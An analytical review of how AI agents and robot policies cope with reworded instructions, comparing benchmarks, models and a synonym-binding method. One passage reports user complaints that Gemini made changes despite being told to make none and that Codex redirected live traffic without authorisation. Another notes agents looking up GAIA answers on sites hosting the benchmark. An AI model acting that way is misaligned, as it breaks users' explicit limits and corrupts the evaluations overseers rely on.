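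Fei and colleagues' paraphrase results don't support their conclusion that the robots ignored language altogether. Their rewordings included "propel the flat surface used for holding food" for pushing a plate. Rewording lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points across ten policies. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points and its predecessor OpenVLA lost 49.7. If the instruction had no influence on the robots, rewording it would have changed their scores only by chance.

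Their results with blank instructions also conflict with other evidence. They report a large drop in performance only on LIBERO-Long, but LIBERO-Goal should be nearly impossible without an instruction, as Lian and colleagues found.

Newer policies score well on the same rewordings. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded on 83.9% of them, compared with 96.8% on the standard LIBERO tasks. The paper notes that this comparison doesn't show that the model understands all variations in language. Some of those successes may come from recognising the scene.

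### A robot that rewording barely affected

*COLOSSEUM V2* (Morgan, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies on 28 simulated tasks, with 20 rewordings of each instruction. Rewording changed average success by less than 1% for ACT, a small policy without robot pretraining. For π₀.₅, a pretrained vision-language-action model, success fell by 19.2% on one-arm tasks and 24.0% on two-arm tasks.

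The paper calls the π₀.₅ figures percentage decreases without making clear whether they are relative changes or percentage points. The difference is large because the policy averaged only about 13% success on the two-arm tasks before any rewording. It can't have lost 24 points on average across all of them, but the paper's averages leave out tasks with less than 10% success, and it could have lost that much on the easier tasks. The figures show that rewording hurt π₀.₅, but they are a poor basis for comparing its sensitivity with that of other robots.

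Morgan and colleagues suggest that ACT coped with paraphrases because its text encoder, CLIP, stayed frozen while the rest of the policy trained, so sentences with the same meaning still produced similar vectors. But many of the tasks look different from one another, such as one with a dish rack and another with a hammer and a nail. ACT may have recognised the task from the images, which would also explain its steady scores on paraphrases.

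### Limits that appear only in the instruction

The limits a user sets are often not visible in the agent's environment. An online shop shows the same "buy" button whether or not the user said to spend less than $50, and a folder looks the same whether or not the user said to delete nothing. An agent that chooses its actions mainly from its environment is likely to break such limits whenever the usual next step would break them.

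The closest evidence is from Liu and colleagues' WebShop tests, where the new task differed from the old one by a single option, such as a colour. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B repeated the old, unsuitable action in 34.8% of responses. A version of TPNLL for reinforcement learning reduced this to 28.4%. These tests changed what the user wanted to buy, so results may differ for prohibitions or spending limits.

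Liu and colleagues also cite two complaints that users posted on GitHub in 2026. One user reported that Google's Gemini made many changes despite explicit instructions to make none, and another that OpenAI's Codex redirected a live service's traffic without authorisation. Both are individual accounts, and either failure could have had another cause, such as a misunderstanding or a long history that made the instruction easy to miss.

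Paraphrase tests can't reveal this weakness, because every rewording keeps the same limit. A developer can instead run the agent in the same scene with and without the limit and check whether its actions change. When a mistake would be serious, the developer can enforce the limit in software, for example by capping payments or withholding permission to delete files.

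## The case that stronger models outgrow the problem

An ALFWorld agent practises on 12 sentence templates, while a large general-purpose language model learns from text in which millions of people ask for similar things in different ways. On this view, sensitivity to wording is a weakness of small models and narrow training, and should shrink as models become more capable. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are both ordinary English, so a strong model should treat them alike without special practice.

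The view fits prompted agents best. Their language models are frozen in both senses, although the models' developers may have trained them on similar tasks. Outsiders usually can't check whether they did.

Prompted GPT-4o-mini lost little of its success when Gu and colleagues renamed WebShop's actions, which supports this view. A more direct test is whether newer and more accurate models lose less of their success when only the wording of a user's request changes.

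### Would a perfect agent be robust?

Rabanser and colleagues answer a broad form of this view in an appendix, where they consider the objection that nobody needs to measure reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. For example, an agent that always succeeds can't give different outcomes on different runs. They accept this for perfect agents, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

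They concede more than they need to about rewording. Perfect success on a benchmark's original instructions doesn't guarantee success on other instructions. GiGPO-7B, the fine-tuned ALFWorld agent, was nearly perfect on the original wording, but its success rate fell by more than a third on paraphrases. Only an agent that succeeds on every wording is certain to be robust, and that is true by definition. We need tests to find out whether greater capability makes agents robust to rewording.

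### Fifteen models on reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation or reading files, and an answer must match the correct one exactly. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings, and it succeeds if the final database is correct. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

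The agents attempted each original task five times and were also given five versions of it reworded in the style of hurried typing. The score, a capped ratio, is the share of the original success that remains after the rewording.

The table compares older and newer models from the same product lines and adds the oldest model in the study. The scores come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, including its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, its *Provider* page for Google and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5. The τ-bench ratios for the Google models are calculated from averages over both benchmarks and could be off by 0.02.

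| Model | Released | GAIA success | GAIA capped ratio | τ-bench success | τ-bench capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.69 | 59.0% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.88 | 80.8% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.82 | 71.8% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.86 | 82.1% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 60.3% | 0.87 |
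| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.66 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

In all three product lines, the newer model kept a larger share of its success on both benchmarks when tasks were reworded. The newer models also did better on reworded GAIA questions than their predecessors did on the originals. Multiplying GPT-5.5's success rate on the original questions by the share it kept gives about 57% on reworded ones, compared with GPT-5.2's 33% on the originals. Switching to the newer model would raise a user's success rate far more than careless phrasing would lower it.

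The pattern across all 15 models is weaker. The five that solved more than 60% of GAIA had an average ratio of 0.88, and the other ten averaged 0.79. But the fourth most accurate model, which solved 68.5%, kept only 77% of its success, while one that solved 34.4% lost nothing. The correlation between success rate and ratio is about 0.4 on GAIA and about 0.1 when both benchmarks are averaged. With only 15 models, either correlation could be due to chance.

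The τ-bench ratios are particularly uncertain because one task out of 26 changes the success rate by almost 4 percentage points. A single task could account for most of the difference between the two Gemini Pro models. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect ratio is based on a success rate equivalent to about five tasks.

### Modest gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. This conclusion is often a poor guide to how agents handle rewording. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness averages three measures, so prompt robustness makes up one-ninth of the total. They report that robustness and calibration (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) generally improve with model size, while smaller models are often at least as consistent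 as larger ones. They describe the newest models' gains in prompt robustness as modest.

For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, chance seems to be a bigger problem than wording. Its outcome consistency score was 0.60, which means at least two-fifths of the questions had both successes and failures across identical runs. Rewording lowered its average success rate by about 6 percentage points. A user who rephrases a failed request and then gets a correct answer may credit the new phrasing, though the old one might have worked on a second try.

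As a model improves, wording can also account for a larger share of its remaining failures. Rewording lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's GAIA score by about 14 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by about 10. The older model failed on about 68% of reworded questions and the newer one on 30%. The drop from rewording therefore equaled about a fifth of the older model's failures and almost a third of the newer one's. The newer model is less sensitive to wording by every measure of the drop, but someone trying to eliminate its remaining failures has more reason to work on wording.

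Small drops matter more when an agent has to succeed many times in a row. τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) extends this measure to altered tasks and failing tools, since agents in real use encounter both along with repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of attempts with the original wording and 90% with paraphrases, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of ten successes in a row is 60% with the original wording and 35% with paraphrases, a gap of 25 points instead of 5.

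### Why rewording hurts more on open-ended tasks

The average ratio for all 15 models was 0.82 on GAIA and about 0.90 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits the damage from a misreading because only a few tool calls make sense for any request. An agent asked to change a flight will use the same booking tools however the customer phrases the request. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search, find different pages and move further from the answer at each step.

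The explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in other ways. A GAIA question is a single message, while a τ-bench customer keeps talking and can correct a misunderstanding. GAIA also accepts only an exact answer. The two Gemini Pro models in the table are exceptions to the general pattern, keeping slightly less of their success on τ-bench than on GAIA.

If the explanation is right, an agent will look more robust on a structured task, such as changing bookings, than it would be on open-ended research. GPT-5.5's ratio was 1.00 on τ-bench but 0.91 on GAIA.

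### Rewording compared with tool faults

Rabanser and colleagues also tested how agents cope when their tools fail or the format of their data changes. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their success rate when tools failed, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%. All 15 kept at least 91% when the format changed, but they kept anywhere from 66% to 100% when instructions were reworded. The researchers find it counterintuitive that models can handle real technical failures but have trouble with superficial changes in wording.

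The tests were not equally severe, however. Rewording affected every task, while tool faults affected only some calls. The paper's code for the fault test works as follows:

1. When the agent calls a tool, the program triggers a fault with a probability of 20%.
2. The program then tries to recover up to three times, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If a try succeeds, the tool call goes ahead normally.
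3. The agent receives an error only if all three tries fail.

The chance that a call ends in an error is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about one call in 48. In a task with ten calls, the agent would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one error. The high scores partly reflect the program's own retries, so they are weak evidence that the models recover well from faults.

The format changes are a fairer comparison, and they resemble the renamed actions that disrupted fine-tuned agents. On τ-bench, for example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". GPT-5.5 kept 92% of its success after these changes and GPT-5.2 kept 89%. These small losses fit the view that general models depend less on exact names than agents trained on one interface do. But changing capital letters is much easier to handle than replacing "click" with "press", so these results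 don't show that the models would pass the harder tests.

### Changes of content and changes of layout

Zhang and Guo found that paraphrases and synonyms changed models' answers 19.7 percentage points more often than changes of presentation did, although a model that understands language well should give the same answer when a rewrite keeps the meaning. They tested ten models on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that combine facts from several documents, and paraphrases and synonyms had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 combinations.

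Seven of the ten models were small, with 1 to 9 billion weights. The other three were MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the main combinations used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering but takes no actions. The study is therefore at least as much about reasoning as about agents.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the model family. Without Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the gap averaged 11.1 points across 48 combinations, which implies around 40 points for the 20 that used Qwen. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights also wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and one with 7 billion checked them, so the Qwen results may partly reflect how those models write and judge text.

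Zhang and Guo also sorted some of the combinations by the model's ability and the difficulty of the task:

| Models and tasks | Combinations | Average gap | Combinations with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models: capable, on arithmetic or multi-document questions | 12 | 13.0 points | 10 |
| Original models: weak, or on competition mathematics | 16 | −1.6 points | 4 |
| New model: arithmetic or multi-document questions | 4 | 1.1 points | 3 |
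| New model: competition mathematics | 2 | 0.4 points | 1 |

The new model was Qwen2.5-14B, which the researchers set aside until they had settled on their method. They treat its three positive results out of four as support for their prediction that capable models show the gap on manageable tasks. But the gap was only 1.1 points, compared with 13.0 in the original group, and the statistical significance they report comes from pooling the new results with the old ones.

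The counts are also hard to reconcile. In the top two rows, 14 of the 28 combinations show no positive gap, but only four of all 68 combinations show none. If the 28 are among the 68, as the description of an "original panel" suggests, the two analyses must have measured the gap differently.

These results don't necessarily contradict the view that stronger models outgrow the problem, even though capable models had the larger gap, because the gap is the difference between two kinds of sensitivity and doesn't measure either one alone. Suppose a weak model changes its answer on 50% of paraphrases and 50% of reformatted questions, while a strong one does so on 20% and 5%. The strong model is steadier in both tests, but it has a gap of 15 points while the weak model has a gap of 0. Capable models could therefore have a larger gap because they have learned to ignore layout more completely than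 wording.

Zhang and Guo examined 1,800 recorded runs of Qwen2.5-14B to find where changed answers began. Paraphrases and synonyms usually left the agent's first action the same, but from the second step on, they moved its written reasoning further from the original than layout changes did. They call this "stealth divergence" because someone watching only the first action would miss it. Part of the divergence may be vocabulary, since a model tends to repeat the words of the question. The extra drift made little difference to this model's final answers, which paraphrases and synonyms changed only about 1 percentage point more often than layout changes did.

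### Rewrites that change the task

Some of the 19.7-point gap could come from rewording that changed the meaning. A program made the layout changes and checked that every number, unit and question word was preserved. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and chose the synonyms, and it can drop a condition or pick a word with a different meaning. Such a mistake justifies a different answer, and it affects only the paraphrase and synonym side of the comparison.

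The checks don't rule this out. Zhang and Guo had MiMo-V2.5-Pro judge again 1,486 of the cases the Qwen judge had decided, and the two models agreed only moderately. Their kappa score was 0.50, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations with MiMo as the judge, far weaker than 64 of 68.

The gaps also depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. Across eight combinations, the gaps measured with the small Qwen model's paraphrases correlated well with those measured with a larger Qwen model's (0.79) but poorly with those measured with MiMo-V2.5-Pro's (0.34). The second figure is very uncertain with only eight combinations, but some gaps may reflect the particular set of paraphrases more than the agent.

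Rabanser and colleagues' rewordings have a similar weakness. GPT-4o wrote them under an instruction to keep all the information, and the filter the paper describes removed only formatting errors and very short texts. In one published example, a customer asks for a flight with three checked bags. The rewording says "I'll have a few bags with me---three total", which doesn't make clear that they are checked bags. An agent that took them for hand luggage could enter the wrong number in the booking and fail the task. The example shows that a natural rewording can lose a detail, though a careful agent could ask the customer, and the example comes from a more heavily reworded set than the one behind the main results.

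No model can outgrow failures caused by rewordings that change the correct outcome, because a stronger model may follow the altered request even more faithfully. If 5% of rewordings change the outcome, an agent that understands every sentence perfectly would score 0.95. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on GAIA, so even a few faulty rewordings could account for a large part of its apparent sensitivity. To measure the rest, researchers would need people to check the rewordings on which strong models fail.

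### Failures in the software around the model

An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that passes it requests, runs its tools and reads its output. A benchmark gives one score to the whole system, so a fault in the software can look like a failure of understanding. Suppose a company's help service sends a request to its cancellation agent only if the message contains the word "cancel". A customer who writes "end my plan" gets the wrong menu, and a stronger language model would not help because the model never sees the message.

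A developer can tell the two apart by giving the same reworded request directly to the model, with the same tools and information. If the model chooses the right action, the fault is in the software. If it doesn't, the developer can run both the original and the reworded request several times to see whether the wording or chance caused the failure.

Rabanser and colleagues found several faults of this kind in their own GAIA software before they published the final results. Their agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of code was missing. The agents also had a special function for reading files but none for writing them. Improving a model's grasp of language would not have fixed either fault.

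Other faults made the agents look better than they were. The folder that held each question also held its answer, and file names revealed that the question came from GAIA. The researchers found many cases in which an agent went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answer. Such lookups could also distort a paraphrase test, because an agent that searches for a question's exact text may no longer find the copy once the question is reworded. The researchers removed the answers and the revealing file names, and blocked common websites that host copies.

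Errors in a benchmark's answer key can lower an agent's score as much as rewording the commands does. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 52.8% of attempts on the full set of τ-bench airline tasks and 71.8% on the 26 that passed the audit. That 19-point gap is larger than the drop that rewording caused for any model in the table above.

The results still depend on the software. Rabanser and colleagues used one setup for each benchmark and note that another could give different results. A company that wants to know how its own agent handles rephrased requests has to test the complete system, including any program that sorts or rewrites messages before the model reads them.

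## Do agents forget what words mean or fail to apply what they know?

An agent that fetches a book when told "book" but fails when told "novel" may have lost the meaning of "novel" during training, or it may still know the meaning but not use it when it acts. A small model may never have known the word. If training erases word knowledge, developers should protect the language model's weights by freezing them or limiting how much they can change. If the knowledge survives but goes unused, they should work on binding, the step that connects a word in the instruction to an object the agent has observed.

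LLaRP's language model stayed frozen during training, so its failures on phrases such as "purple fruit" show that an agent can fail without forgetting what words mean. For agents whose weights did change, the main evidence is ALFWorld-Para, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026. Its agents' weights changed during fine-tuning and were frozen only for testing.

### How much success the agents lost

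Kim and colleagues used the benchmark's 6,554 instructions (226 household goals, each reworded in 29 ways) to test five prompted models with 7 to 24 billion weights. They also tested four reinforcement-learning methods, PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA, each on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The methods differ mainly in how they credit individual actions for a reward, and StraTA also makes the agent write a strategy before it starts.

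Every model lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate. The largest prompted model, Mistral-Small-3-24B, lost the least, falling from 80.7% to 63.8%, and PPO-1.5B lost the most, from 56.5% to 27.1%.

Some rankings changed too. PPO-7B led GRPO-7B by 10.2 percentage points on the original instructions but trailed it by 1.1 on paraphrases. StraTA-1.5B led GiGPO-1.5B by 7.2 points on the original instructions but trailed it by 0.6 on paraphrases. The original leads disappeared, but the gaps on paraphrases are too small to show which method is better.

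### Synonyms cause most of the damage

The table separates paraphrases that changed only the request from those that added a word to each object name or replaced the name with a synonym.

| Agent | Names kept | Word added | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3-24B, prompted | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 46.4% | 36.3% | 5.9% |
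| GiGPO-7B, fine-tuned | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
| StraTA-7B, fine-tuned | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| GiGPO-1.5B, fine-tuned | 78.3% | 67.2% | 18.2% |

Every agent in the table did worst with synonyms, although the two largest prompted models kept much more of their success than the fine-tuned agents did. When only the request changed, success dropped most when it was rephrased as a question ("is the book in the sidetable yet?") or a hint.

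### Testing word knowledge separately

Kim and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning had erased the synonyms' meanings. For each of the benchmark's 111 substitute names, they asked every model which of ALFWorld's 82 object and furniture types the name meant. The full list of types appeared in every prompt, so random guessing would be right 1.2% of the time. They asked in five ways, including a direct question, a sentence to complete and an order to a household robot, and averaged the scores.

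The 7-billion-parameter models matched nearly 80% of the names correctly, and fine-tuning made almost no difference. The fine-tuned models mostly missed the same names as the original model, many of them rare expressions such as "range eye" for a stove burner and "bath tissue spindle" for a toilet-paper holder. These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning did not erase the models' knowledge of the names.

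A model that scores near 80% could still fail some synonym instructions for lack of knowledge, because a typical one replaces two names. If the model has a 78% chance of recognizing each new name and the two are independent, it recognizes both about 61% of the time. Multiplying that by GiGPO-7B's 89.2% success rate with familiar names gives an expected success rate of about 54%. Its actual rate was 12.1%, so missing knowledge explains only part of the loss.

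The same calculation gives a different result for the smaller models, which matched only about half of the names. It predicts that GiGPO-1.5B would succeed about 20% of the time, close to its actual 18.2%, so its failures could come largely from words it never knew. StraTA-1.5B, however, succeeded only 7.0% of the time, much less than its knowledge would predict. These estimates are rough because names differ in frequency and an agent can sometimes guess correctly.

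### Seeing an object without taking it

An agent could also fail because it never finds the object. Kim and colleagues checked this with the taken rate:

taken rate = steps at which the agent takes the target / steps at which the target is in view and not yet taken

Both numbers include the step at which the agent takes the object. The fine-tuned agents took the target at more than 90% of these steps with the original names, but at between 20% and 56% with synonyms, depending on the agent. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took the target at 41.3% of these steps with synonyms, and some of the agents trained from it did worse.

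The taken rate gives extra weight to long failures. Suppose an agent takes a book on first seeing it in one episode, but in another looks at the book for nine steps and never takes it. Its taken rate is 1 in 10, though it took the book in half of the episodes. The rate also leaves out furniture, so it doesn't show whether an agent holding the right book recognises the "end table". It does show that many failures happen with the object in view.

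### How BINDIntent chooses an object

Kim and colleagues built BINDIntent, a small program that rewrites the instruction before the agent reads it. The program leaves the agent's weights alone and makes no extra calls to a language model. It works in these steps:

1. Find the object names in the instruction, such as "novel" and "end table".
2. Measure how far each name is from every object label seen so far. The distance is 1 − cos(E(w₁), E(w₂)), where E(w) is a word's vector in ConceptNet Numberbatch, a public set of word vectors built partly from a database of relations between words.
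3. Choose the closest label as the best match. For this choice, the program subtracts the average vector of all labels seen, because household words share features that make them look alike.
4. Admit only labels within a distance limit. The limit starts at zero and grows by 0.04 per step, so the program has time to look for an exact match before it considers a synonym.
5. Estimate p, the chance that an unseen object would be farther from the name than the best match is.
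6. Calculate P = pᵏ, where k is the number of places the agent has yet to look inside. P is the estimated chance that the best match will remain the best.
7. Decide at random whether to substitute the label, so that the total probability of having done so equals the highest P reached so far.

To estimate p, the program fits a Weibull distribution to the distances of the admitted labels. Under this distribution, the chance that a distance exceeds z is exp(−(z/η)^β), where η sets the scale and β the shape. The program averages over all values of η and β, giving more weight to those that fit the observed distances. It can't do this reliably with fewer than three admitted labels, so it then sets P to n/(n + k), where n is the number of labels seen.

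In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for a novel, and the agent finds an object labeled "book" at a distance of 0.38. "Book" becomes eligible at step 10, when the limit reaches 0.40. By step 15, two labels at greater distances are also eligible, and the program estimates p at 0.9. With ten drawers still closed, P is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. After the agent opens seven of them, P is 0.9³, or about 73%, if p has not changed. If the program has not yet made the substitution, it now does so with probability (0.73 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 58%.

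The agent then reads "book" instead of "novel" and can act on a familiar command. If it later finds an object labeled "novel", that becomes the best match and the instruction changes back to "novel".

### Gains and costs

BINDIntent raised the fine-tuned agents' success on synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 points and their overall success by 7.0 to 20.6 points. The table compares it with two alternatives. "Closest label" makes the substitution immediately, while "Ask the model" at every step has the agent's own language model choose an observed object or answer "None". Each cell gives success on synonyms, then on all paraphrases.

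| Agent | No help | Closest label | Ask the model | BINDIntent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 12.1% / 61.8% | 41.9% / 54.1% | 23.9% / 65.3% | 57.6% / 77.4% |
| StraTA-1.5B | 7.0% / 53.2% | 63.7% / 73.7% | 11.5% / 50.8% | 56.1% / 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.7% / 60.1% | 27.8% / 34.7% | 49.2% / 59.5% | 52.8% / 64.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B | 44.2% / 63.8% | 28.7% / 34.9% | 55.0% / 64.5% | 56.5% / 66.8% |

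Immediate substitution usually hurts performance, because the right object may not have appeared yet. It cut GiGPO-7B's success rate from 89.2% to 62.5% on instructions that kept the original names.

BINDIntent also lowered success for the larger prompted models when the instruction kept the original names, by 2.8 points for Mistral-Small-3-24B, 3.3 for Phi-4-14B and 4.2 for Qwen3-14B. All three still gained overall, but a company whose users rarely choose synonyms could see success fall after adding it. It adds negligible computing time, at 0.38 milliseconds per step compared with 107 for querying Mistral-Small-3-24B.

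The estimate of what remains unseen affects average success less than the method's design suggests. In one test, Kim and colleagues made the program ignore unexplored places and substitute a label as soon as one fell within the distance limit. GiGPO-7B's overall success was 77.2%, almost the same as with the full method. The simpler rule did better than the full method on synonyms, at 65.4%, and worse on everything else. If only one request in ten contained synonyms, these results imply success rates of about 85% with the full method, 82% with the simpler rule and 80% with neither.

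BINDIntent gets its word knowledge from Numberbatch, so its success does not prove that the agent knew the synonyms. Asking the agent's own model is a better test. Doing so nearly doubled GiGPO-7B's success on synonyms, so the model had some usable knowledge, but the gain was much smaller than BINDIntent's. Among the four 1.5-billion-weight agents, it helped two slightly on synonyms but lowered overall success for all four, as one would expect of models that know only half of the names.

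### The same test in ScienceWorld

Kim and colleagues repeated the study with ScienceWorld-Para, which rewords 82 tasks from the science simulator in the same 29 ways. They tested the four reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen2.5-7B. ScienceWorld scores an agent from 0 to 100 for progress on its task, and paraphrases lowered the agents' average scores by 10% to 20% in relative terms.

Synonyms again lowered scores the most. The mean score was 50.9 with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the request changed, and 29.9 when only the object names were replaced with synonyms. After fine-tuning, the agents matched 69.8% to 73.5% of the names, compared with 71.2% before. With synonyms, their taken rates ranged from 4.2% to 65.9%, and every agent's rate was lower than with the original names.

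BINDIntent helped less here, adding 7.0 to 10.2 points on synonyms and 2.1 to 3.4 points overall. For two of the four agents, asking their own model worked better than BINDIntent on synonyms. The replication supports the finding that knowledge survives fine-tuning, though the same research group ran it and used the same base model.

### Is a complete list a fair test?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at binding when part of the room is out of sight. Their word test gives a model the whole list of types and requires one answer, so the model can eliminate the other 81. An acting agent has a shorter list that keeps growing, and it can always continue searching. The two tasks therefore differ in difficulty as well as in the knowledge they require.

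One test would be to show the agent every label in the room during the episode. If it then took the book when asked for a novel, the problem was that it couldn't see the objects. If it still didn't, the cause would more likely be a habit of acting on exact names, similar to the prompt overfitting of agents trained on one format. Two details suggest that hidden objects are only part of the explanation. ALFWorld lists all the furniture at the start, though the benchmark never tests furniture names on their own. ScienceWorld shows everything in the current room, including the contents of containers, and synonyms still caused large losses there.

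Some of the synonyms also give an agent a reason to hesitate. The instructions to the model that wrote them allowed narrower terms, such as "gala" for an apple, "merlot" for a wine bottle and "sourdough" for bread. An agent that sees an "apple" can't tell whether it is a gala, and a careful assistant might keep looking for one. Using "novel" for a book causes the same problem, because many books are not novels.

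The researchers' human check doesn't settle this, because their annotators had a list of the environment's objects beside each pair of commands, the same advantage the models had in the word test. The check does limit how many substitutions were plainly wrong. About 113 of the 328 sampled instructions used synonyms, so even if all nine questionable cases were among them, only 8% of the synonym instructions would be questionable, far too few to explain GiGPO-7B's loss of 77 points.

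### Would other training erase more?

ALFWorld-Para's fine-tuned agents were all trained with reinforcement learning, which tends to preserve earlier abilities better than imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while imitation reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing earlier abilities.

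Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from those it would have given before. They measure this shift with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, while imitation can move the model toward answers it would rarely have given. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to training on the model's own answers, and finds that imitation causes less forgetting when developers regularly refresh its examples with such answers.

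An agent trained on another model's recorded runs could therefore have lost more word knowledge than GiGPO-7B did. Kim and colleagues did not test such agents, so their result should not be extended to systems like AgentLM.

A low score after training does not prove that a model has lost knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) separates a model's knowledge from its ability to apply that knowledge to a task, and argues that training often damages only that ability. Palit, Draye and colleagues demonstrated this with invented biographies in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They trained a model on two sets of facts and then only on new ones. Recall of one old set collapsed, partly recovered without further practice on it, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift common to all the old facts, which hid them, while the later decline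 came from lasting changes to individual facts.

The 7-billion-parameter agents in ALFWorld-Para have a milder problem than Palit and colleagues' model had during its collapse. They can still give most of the words' meanings when asked, so freezing their weights would protect knowledge they haven't lost.

### Larger models

The largest model tested in ALFWorld-Para has 24 billion parameters. Independent tests of the benchmark are hard to find so soon after its release. Related studies of larger models also distinguish between what a model knows and how it acts, but they don't replace object names with synonyms.

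In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave 18 systems 19,663 situations, some from ALFWorld, and asked them separately about the facts and the next action. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 chose a wrong action, it had answered every factual question about the situation correctly 85% of the time. This resembles the gap in ALFWorld-Para, but the figure overstates how often GPT-6.1 failed to apply what it knew, because 34% of those "wrong" actions in ALFWorld were as good as the expected ones. The questions may also have left out facts that the decision required.

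The researchers therefore built 1,200 situations in which four facts and a list of rules fully determined the right action. When GPT-6.1 was given only the facts, it always chose correctly. When it had to extract them from a history of events, it chose correctly 92.8% of the time. In 60 of its 86 errors, it also answered at least one of the four factual questions incorrectly, so its errors were mostly misreadings of the history. By contrast, several faster systems that answer without written reasoning got nearly all the facts right but chose the wrong action about 20% of the time.

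Reasoning before acting also narrowed the gap in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which tested whether models recognise that a task needs a tool and then call one. In one version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly outnumbered the reverse by 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points in the version that reasons first. Reasoning might help with synonyms in the same way, but an agent that has never seen inside a drawer still has to guess whether it holds a better match.

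### Robots that choose correctly and still fail

Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, studied NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a robot policy whose vision-language model stayed frozen while the rest learned the LIBERO tasks. The robot was instructed to pick up one of two bowls, either the one on the stove or the one on the wooden cabinet. When synonyms such as "sideboard" replaced "wooden cabinet", it approached the correct bowl in 223 of 250 attempts, compared with 4 of 150 with made-up words, so it was using the synonyms' meaning. Yet it completed the task in only 67.6% of attempts with synonyms, compared with 100% with the original words.

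This failure comes later in the task than the one in ALFWorld, where agents often don't pick up the object at all. The fix also left the language model unchanged. Kurihara and Sunamoto trained the policy further with a few alternative names for the landmarks, and success on four cabinet synonyms that were not in the training rose to between 98.5% and 100%. The same training with only the original instructions left success at 61.5% to 65%. Training just the connector, the small network between the vision-language model and the part that generates movements, also worked. They tested one policy on two tasks, and the fix made a difference on only one of the tasks.

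*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports similar evidence from VLA-Adapter, whose language model changes little in training. For 67.5% of paraphrases, the robot's predicted movements were closer to those for the correct original instruction than to those for any of nine other tasks. Replacing the paraphrase's internal language features with those of the original instruction, just before the last stage of choosing a movement, raised success from 60% to 96%. The comparison of movements is better evidence that much of the paraphrase's meaning survived, because the replacement would help even if the meaning had been lost.

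## How much of the failure on new robot tasks is due to wording?

A robot that fails when someone says "put the keyboard on the towel" may not know how to pick up a keyboard, or it may have the skill but not respond to the word "keyboard". If the skill is missing, the developer has to collect more demonstrations, but if the wording is the problem, the same robot could succeed with a different request.

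A single score on new tasks can't separate these causes, because each task normally comes with only one instruction. Researchers can try many wordings of each new task to see whether any of them works, or reword tasks that the robot already does well. The complete robot policies in this section learned from demonstrations and are frozen only at test time, except where the text says that a part was also frozen during training.

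### Single words that decide success

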